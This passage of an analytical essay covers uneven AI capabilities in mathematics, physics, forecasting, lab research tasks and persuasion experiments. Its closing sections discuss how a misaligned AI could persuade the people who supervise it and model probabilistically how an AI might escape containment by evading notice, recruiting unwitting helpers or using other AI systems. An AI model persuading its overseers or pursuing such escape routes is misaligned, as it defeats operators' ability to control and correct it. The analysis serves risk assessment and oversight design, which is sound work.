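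In an interview with Epoch AI before these results, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed the possibility that AI's mathematical abilities would stay jagged for a long time, and whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. Progress has been faster than that question implied, but a 9% success rate is consistent with jagged abilities within mathematics.

Theoretical physics looks similar wherever a problem has a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

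Chandra and colleagues deliberately kept problems that AI could already solve. Removing such problems makes a test harder, but it also makes models look worse than they would be in a physicist's ordinary work. Grading errors can also make models look worse. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-graded models' answers and found that leading benchmarks had broken evaluations and scores already close to the maximum.

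These tests cover only part of a physicist's job. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, starts from the premise that an answer can match the reference number without the argument behind it being right, and that a hard problem doesn't by itself test whether a model can extend a theory. Physicists also have to decide which assumption to relax and recognize when an odd result deserves a month's work, and there is no answer key for those decisions.

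It is also hard to tell how much the ease of checking answers contributed to AI's success in mathematics and how much it only made that success visible. OpenAI's Olympiad team, for example, did not use formal proof software. If a model became equally good at, say, interpreting medieval charters, no program could confirm it, and people might take years to notice.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

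Research at an AI company includes both checkable work and judgement, so it should be a good place to test the theory. OpenAI has estimated how often its agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, finish the work that its researchers hand to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the change from March to October:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
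|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The models improved over this period, but researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026, AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) describes the second kind as complex inference coding in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

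The feedback theory doesn't easily explain the low figure. Serving code seems easy to check, because a developer can run it, compare its output with the right output, and time it. Coding is also where AI developers have spent the most on training. Checking may be harder than it seems, since code that works on one machine can still fail when a million people use it at once. The pretraining data may also have contained nothing like OpenAI's private software. Monitoring is more repetitive, and Shanteau found that repetition is one feature of tasks that experts do well.

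A success rate alone doesn't show who is ahead, either. If most of the OpenAI engineers' first attempts at serving code also fail, the agents could be closer to the engineers' level at serving code than at monitoring.

OpenAI's September report of the same title has another limitation. Its success rates include only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. This probably excluded much of the work with the poorest feedback, such as choosing a research direction. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

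The evidence on judgement comes mostly from interviews. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

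### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*. A model with a four-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. Its estimates for long tasks were less certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

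Automatic scoring can overstate a model's ability. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of software tasks. When METR's reviewers read the code, none of it was ready to add to the project as written. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was too hard to maintain. A program can check whether code works much more easily than whether other programmers will be able to understand it later.

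METR therefore added more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

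This is what the feedback theory predicts, although the weak areas are improving too. METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, though a passable design can apparently still be useless.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark tasks with real ones, using the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. METR's figure for that length was 33 times what OpenAI found for its own researchers' tasks and 41 times what Google found for its employees' tasks.

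The exact multiples are not very reliable, because Naam estimated the benchmark figures from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But estimation error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Poor feedback is only one possible cause. Real tasks often come with vague instructions and depend on conversations the agent never heard, which would also make them hard for a new employee.

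### Weak spots that were easy to check

Some of AI's most puzzling failures have been at tasks with excellent feedback, such as reading analog clocks. A program can draw a million clock faces and label each with the correct time. Yet in September 2025 the best model on the ClockBench test read only 13.3% of clocks correctly, while people read 89.1%. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2026) put the best model at about 50%, so part of the gap had closed by spring 2026.

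The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 are also easy to score, because a player either completes a level or doesn't. The leading models overcame most of their weakness at these games within months.

A shop gives its owner clear feedback in the form of money. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an early experiment in which an AI system ran a shop for Anthropic's employees. The system sometimes made up a payment address, so it couldn't receive the money. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

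A human shopkeeper would probably have noticed the missing payments within a day and changed something. An AI system whose weights don't change has to find them in its records, unless its developer trains it on the results. A weakness is easy to remove when results are easy to check, but someone still has to work on removing it. Reading clocks may have stayed difficult for AI for so long because few customers would pay for it.

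These cases fit the third position fairly well. They are also a reason not to treat an embarrassing failure as a sign of a deep limit. The failures that get the most attention tend to be on tasks that are simple for people and easy to score, and developers can usually fix those failures once they choose to.

### Forecasting

Judging by people's experience, forecasting world events should be one of AI's weakest areas. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning may wait months to learn whether the candidate won, and either result is compatible with a good forecast. If events the forecaster puts at 70% really happen 60% of the time, it would take roughly 100 results to detect the error with reasonable confidence.

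Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, had another reason to doubt that AI would do much better than people. They think chance plays such a large part in some domains that skilled people are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve. They therefore predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

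AI should stay behind the best people if slow feedback is the obstacle, but it should catch up with them and then stop improving if the obstacle is chance.

It has caught up. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Its scores are logarithmic, so for a yes-or-no question the professionals' lead is:

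lead = 100 × (ln p₁ − ln p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the professionals and the AI systems gave to what happened. In spring 2025 the professionals' average lead was 20 points per question, which is about the lead they would have if they said 60% and the AI systems said 49%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026. That is a statistical tie, equivalent to 60% against 59.8%. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026.

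In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won it before. This is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because winning a contest with many entrants usually takes luck as well as skill.

The simple version of the feedback theory fails for forecasting. One reason may be that slow feedback is a problem mainly for people, who have to wait for events to happen. A developer can take thousands of questions that were settled after a model's training text ends, ask the model to forecast them without letting it search for the answers, and grade the forecasts the same day. Each outcome is still noisy, but the noise mostly averages out over 10,000 questions. A machine needs a large record of outcomes, and forecasting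 has one. There is no such record for choosing a research direction, because nobody knows what would have come of the directions that researchers didn't take.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since a tie isn't a meaningful lead. They would expect two tied seasons in a row if both sides had reached a limit, but the same results could appear if AI were in the middle of overtaking people, and two seasons are too few to tell which is happening. Metaculus could learn more by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If both teams are close to the limit, the average can't be much better than either of them, so a much better average would show that at least one team had missed something it could have learned.

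### Whether the gap is growing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results support the existence of a gap. Naam also finds that performance on OpenAI's real tasks fell further behind the benchmark forecasts between June and October.

Showing that the gap is growing is harder, because the two kinds of task have no common unit of measurement. If a model's time horizon doubles while its test designs go from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", we can't tell which has improved more. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the apparent gap might also disappear if people did both the benchmark tasks and the open-ended tasks under the same conditions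 as the models.

Scores are rising on both sides of the gap, as Cedar's did, so the gap could keep growing without leaving people ahead. Whether people have a lasting advantage depends more on how fast AI improves on open-ended tasks than on the size of the gap.

### Why a good average doesn't show which tasks to hand over

People decide whether to use AI one task at a time, and an average score doesn't help much with that. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains why by comparing an AI system to a bridge. The tasks a user might bring are points along the bridge. At some points, the pylons, the system has the right answer. Between pylons, it has to estimate from the nearest right answers, and its estimates get less reliable as the gap widens, just as a longer plank sags more.

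Suppose that the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also makes trains seem fuller to passengers than to the railway company, because most passengers are on the full ones.

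In Gans's model, the expected squared error at a point depends on its distances a and b from the two nearest pylons:

error = (a × b) / (a + b)

In the middle of the short span this is 0.5, and in the middle of the long one it is 2. Averaged along a whole span, it comes to a sixth of the span's length. The benefit of using the system is 1 − error / q, where q is larger when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch. Using no AI has a benefit of zero. With q set to 1, the results are:

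| Span | Share of tasks | Average error | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 metres | 80% | 1.33 | −0.33 |

Someone who can't see the pylons and uses the system for every task gets an average benefit of −0.13, so they would do better without it. If they had relied on the average span of 5 metres, they would have expected a benefit of 0.17 and wrongly chosen to use the system. Someone who can see the pylons and uses the system only on short spans gains 0.13 per task.

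If the number of pylons doubles, so that the spans are 1 metre and 4 metres, the average benefit of using the system for everything rises to 0.43, and it becomes worth using even blindly. But the longer spans still contain 80% of tasks and have an average error four times as large as on the shorter ones. Gans uses this to explain why AI can improve steadily on benchmarks and still surprise its users with failures.

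The paradox depends on where users' tasks fall. If a benchmark samples tasks the way users do, its average already gives the long spans their full weight. Developers also have good reason to put pylons where most people cross, in which case users would meet fewer long spans than the model implies. Either way, users can't see which span they are on. The consultants with GPT-4 did much better on the shoe tasks and much worse on the brand task, and training in how to use the system didn't help them notice the difference.

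Users can learn from experience where a system is reliable, but Gans calculates that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. Learning also requires feedback. A programmer finds out within minutes that an AI system's code doesn't run, but a manager who follows its advice about a merger may never find out that the advice was bad. People are therefore likely to be slowest to discover AI's weaknesses in the same domains where developers find them hardest to fix.

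## What unevenness means for persuasion risk

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast on social media that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it a week later in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. If Altman was right about this uneven progress, anyone who tracked only scores in mathematics, coding and science could miss the danger, because a system might look unremarkable on those tests and already be better than any person at changing minds.

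Others think persuasion has a low ceiling, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests is one version of that view. This view combines the claim that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anything can be with the claim that nobody, human or machine, has much effect on settled opinions outside a laboratory. Recent experiments are strong evidence against the first claim, but the second has held up much better.

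### AI against expert persuaders

Early comparisons of AI and human persuaders used single written messages. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages moved readers two or three points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' messages did, but on several issues there was no clear difference.

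Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments that measured opinions, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched them with an AI system or a human persuader for a text chat, without revealing which. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

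The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard:

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
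| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten issues, picking the ones they expected to argue best.

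During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The last row of the table compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. In that comparison, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching may have closed about a third of it.

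No individual did better than the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 318 separate scores for the persuaders in the first two experiments, and the highest was 4.0 points below the AI's average. Among people who had started out against the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different human groups.

The canvassers' result fits the research on human expertise. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations, yet the canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had won the tournament. Typing to a stranger about energy policy may have too little in common with asking for a donation for the skill to transfer.

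The fourth experiment therefore tested 18 canvassers at fundraising, their own line of work. They came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After each chat, the participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the same charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

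So AI is superhuman at this task under these conditions, unless some untested group, such as politicians or experienced salespeople, is much better than champion debaters. The timing also gives Altman's forecast some support, because the persuasion experiments began in October 2025, when even the best models still misread most analog clocks.

### Why the AI won

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' length and speed.

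Slowing the AI down was easy, but the models didn't keep closely to a word limit. The researchers therefore adjusted the limit every day:

new limit = (target − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the data already collected. If the target were 51 words and the model had averaged 61 words over the first half of the experiment, the limit for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words.

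With these restrictions, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points. The estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. People who talked to the restricted AI also rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

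Increasing the number of claims from 12 to 37 (about 1.6 doublings) added 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If the effect is logarithmic, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the AI would need 74 claims to gain another 2.6 points, and many readers would probably stop reading first. More throughput alone is therefore unlikely to make AI vastly more persuasive than it is now.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made 12 and only tied with them. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better claims or presenting them more convincingly.

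*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests confident wording as another mechanism. In its experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than people did, and these words predicted success. Confident wording doesn't explain why the debaters lost, because the AI that beat them used fewer such words than they did.

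### Speed or insight into people?

The most natural reading is that the AI won because it could recall relevant facts on almost any subject and write them down very quickly, not because it had any special understanding of the people it talked to. A model uses the same two abilities to summarise a contract or answer a medical question, so they are common elements in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense. An AI that is superhuman at persuasion for this reason needn't be any good at noticing that a colleague is upset or guessing what a rival will do next.

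This reading also explains how commercial models could beat specialists without training designed for persuasion. The researchers only instructed them to provide information. The models' success is some evidence for the second position, that general ability makes a system better at everything. It isn't conclusive, because the models' pretraining text contains a lot of political argument, and their developers have trained them to hold conversations that users like.

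It is also reasonable to see answering an objection with six relevant facts in a second as a real skill, not just speed. The persuader has to select the facts, and a random list of statistics about the right topic would presumably persuade few people. Even the restricted AI did as well as some of the world's best debaters, who had prepared for weeks.

The donation result also supports the counter-reading. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg's group had found that packing a conversation with information changes attitudes but not behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes didn't predict the effect on actions such as signing a petition. So when Claude raised three times as much money as the canvassers, it may have relied on something other than the number of its claims. Participants rated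 Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, whether or not they had donated. The largest gap was for helping them plan how they would act. However, people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about the conversation highly.

Speed and recall probably explain most of AI's lead in changing opinions about policy. It is unclear whether they also explain its lead in getting people to act. The donation experiment didn't include a restricted version of the AI, which would have helped to settle this.

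### Do general test scores give a warning?

If persuasiveness rose in step with general ability, we would get some warning of it from ordinary benchmarks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and measured how much different factors affected persuasiveness.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
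|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | +1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | +0.6 |
| Imitating 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
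| Personal information about the listener | +0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the study's estimate for a hundredfold increase in computing.

The third row describes the most effective training method. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method raised a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop and scores badly on most tests of general ability. General test scores are therefore a poor warning of persuasion risk. They can fail to show that somebody has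 tuned a small model for persuasion, or that a routine update has accidentally made a large one more persuasive.

Results on training are not entirely consistent. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to imitate persuasive arguments, which made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. Further training on which of two arguments had worked better added nothing. Their participants read single texts instead of having a conversation, which may be why imitation had a different effect. In the same experiment, GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text.

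The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each listener. But it fits the idea that the models persuaded people through factual claims rather than insight into people. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

AI's ability to persuade is itself uneven. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divided 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India into three groups of similar size. Gemini 3 Pro tried to push two groups towards a view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, while the third read one-sided information cards. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health. Success in one domain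 was a poor predictor of success in another, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries.

The cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiment, which explains part of this pattern. Gemini's safety training may also have made it cautious about health, since people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. Whatever the causes, a developer who tested a model only on political opinions could miss a problem with financial advice.

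Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in the policy conversations. These techniques appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The instructions made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds about policy, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less successful persuasion. So a filter that catches manipulative language would remove some objectionable behaviour but might leave the AI just as persuasive.

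### Persuading people to their own cost

People lose nothing by changing their opinion about energy policy. The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether AI can persuade people against their interests, because participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz. For each question, a persuader tried to steer them to either the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

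| Quiz takers | Correct when steered towards the right answer | Correct when steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude helped more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and did about twice as much harm as they did when it argued for a wrong answer. Its lead over them was larger for wrong answers.

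Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these persuaders were ordinary online workers rather than trained persuaders, and that only a small quiz bonus was at stake. Their prediction could still be right, but it has less support than before. A better test would compare AI with professional fraudsters or salespeople, though it would be hard to arrange ethically.

The quiz also gave people some protection that a single conversation doesn't. They could learn to distrust Claude over several questions, but only because they sometimes knew the answer. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans were as effective at the end as at the start. When a quiz taker remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5%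 of the time instead of 72.6%.

### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes reading whatever the persuader wrote. Most people don't spend their evenings like that. The effect on a whole population is roughly:

average shift = share of people reached × shift per person reached

If a campaign got 5% of voters into conversations that moved them by 12.9 points, the average voter would move by about 0.6 points.

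The effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The 2025 study found that about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

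Repeated conversations might make up for the fading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a specially built chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After the voters had spent a month getting used to it, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

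Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The main obstacle was lack of opportunity. The researchers chose a subject, basic income, that comes up easily in talk about jobs and money, and after five weeks they added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage such talk. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. But the users whose everyday conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark of 54 words seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

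This is the best evidence for a low ceiling, though it covers only one subject and an AI instructed to be discreet. A company willing to be obvious could do more, but it would risk losing customers. Some users also start political conversations themselves. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. This effect is much smaller than those on policy opinions, as expected when people already know whom they support.

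Speech might remove the AI's advantage, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The final sample of 616 people included a group that didn't talk to the AI. The AI had to keep its replies short. When the researchers instructed it to hold that feminism hasn't gone far enough, people moved 0.96 points towards that view on an 11-point scale. When they gave it the opposite instructions, people moved 0.38 points the other way.

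Short messages can therefore have a sizable effect. But the experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI or people would be more persuasive in speech. People may have an advantage in speech that doesn't show up in typed messages, especially with listeners who know them.

People who talked to GPT-4o with no assigned view also moved, by 0.37 points, towards the view that feminism hasn't gone far enough. Altman has more recently worried about a similar effect. According to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), accidental persuasion by AI concerns him more than a deliberate takeover. Nearly all the study's conversations contained flattery, which had no measurable link with changes of opinion but did make people feel that the AI agreed with them.

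### People who supervise AI systems

The obstacles that protect ordinary users don't protect supervisors very well. Someone who reviews an AI system's plans reads its arguments on purpose, at length and every day, so the AI never has to wait for a chance to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with the wrong goals could persuade the people who audit it. It could do so without reading character better than people do, since a large supply of plausible reasons might be enough.

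Two of their results are worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Knowing more about the issue beforehand only reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders from 7.0 points to 5.4.

Supervisors have some advantages over an online volunteer. They know they are dealing with an AI, they can take their time, and checking is their job. They may also catch the AI in an error and trust it less afterwards, as the quiz takers did. That safeguard fails when the AI knows the subject better than the supervisor and its errors don't show, which is also when supervision is hardest.

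A limit on length would help mainly by making checking possible. If a supervisor needs two minutes to check each claim, twelve claims take 24 minutes, which is feasible for an important decision. Thirty-seven take 74 minutes, and a busy supervisor will probably skim. The limit should apply to the whole case for a decision, because an AI with a limit on each message could send more messages.

Limits on speed are less clearly useful. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so we can't tell how much of the 4.2-point loss came from each. A delay might give readers time to think of objections, but it would do little against a mass campaign, because one operator can run thousands of slow conversations at once.

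The two limits together also leave AI with a lot of persuasive power. The restricted AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as a coached debater, and very few people have ever faced sustained persuasion from a champion debater. The limits would also make AI less useful for honest work, since users often need long answers.

Warnings are easier to implement than limits on length and speed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. This cut the change in their beliefs by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Limiting length and speed had a smaller effect, although the experiments aren't directly comparable. Supervisors presumably know these things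 about AI already, so a warning might help them less.

Velez and colleagues recommend that outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions and check whether the slant of the answers changes. Such audits could catch hidden persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. They would have to cover many subjects, including money and health.

The safest approach for supervisors is to base as few decisions as possible on an AI's argument. If the AI proposes a change to a payment system, one person could read its reasons while another, who hasn't seen them, tests the change. No participant in these experiments was supervising an AI, so it is uncertain how well this would work. A developer could find out by giving its own reviewers a mix of sound and flawed proposals, attaching the AI's written case to half of them, and comparing how many flawed proposals the reviewers approve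 with and without it.

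## What unevenness means for containment

Containment means keeping an AI system within the computers, networks and actions that its operators allow. A system might get out by persuading a supervisor, but most other ways would take several skills, and an uneven system has only some of them. One argument is that these weaknesses protect people, because a plan that needs several skills fails if the system lacks any of them. The opposite argument is that one superhuman skill may be enough to do serious harm, however weak the system is elsewhere.

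### Chains and routes

Suppose that a harmful plan needs five skills. The system is excellent at writing software, finding flaws in it and running servers, and succeeds at each of these steps 99% of the time. It has a 50% chance of going unnoticed and a 10% chance of keeping a complicated plan on course for months. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05

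Almost all of the protection comes from the two weak skills. Making the three strong skills perfect would raise the chance of success by only 0.15 percentage points, while improving the weakest skill from 10% to 20% would double it.

If any one of the five skills is enough to cause the harm, the same system is practically certain to succeed, because it would fail only if it failed at all five, including three at which it almost never fails.

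Reality may lie between these cases, with several separate plans that each need a full set of skills. If there are ten independent chains like the first one, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0485)^10 ≈ 0.39

But real plans are unlikely to be independent. The 10% for long-term planning might mean that people don't know whether the system can plan for months at all. If there is a 10% chance that it always can and a 90% chance that it never can, ten plans are hardly better than one, since they will probably all fail for the same reason. Failed attempts can also expose the system.

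| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt at one plan | 5% |
| Ten independent attempts | 39% |
| One plan, with up to ten independent tries at each step | 65% |
| Ten attempts, but the system either has the planning skill or lacks it | 10% |
| Ten attempts, but operators notice half of the failures and shut the system down | 9% |

The last row is encouraging for operators of AI systems. Even if they catch only half of the failed attempts, they cut the risk from 39% to 9%, and the risk stays at about 9% no matter how many more attempts the system would have made.

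The steps within a plan may be linked too. If nobody is paying attention one week, every step becomes easier at once, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds could be higher than 5%. It can't be higher than 10%, the chance that the weakest step succeeds, because the plan fails without that step.

### Making up for a weak skill

A system can sometimes get around a weak skill without improving it. It might be able to repeat a failed step without starting again, and the third row of the table shows how much difference this makes. It might also use a tool, as a forgetful person uses a calendar, or hand the step to another AI system that is better at it. It could also recruit people, who needn't know what their part of the work is for. If a helper raised the chance of keeping the plan on course from 10% to 90%, the whole plan's chance of success would rise from 5% to 44%.

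The ways a system can work around its weak areas all have drawbacks. A person it recruits may become suspicious and tell someone, and some steps allow only one attempt. Weak areas therefore protect people best at steps the system can neither repeat nor get help with.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala argued the opposite in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. Bostrom had concentrated on an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala thought a smaller advantage would be enough for a catastrophe, and that a system could have one without being generally superintelligent. It might need only a *crucial capability*, such as exceptional skill at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. A system like Ash, far ahead of people in one domain and behind them in others, could then be dangerous.

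The chapter also argues that there are many separate routes to catastrophe and that any one of them would be enough. A good defence against one, such as cyberattacks, does nothing to stop another, such as a disease.

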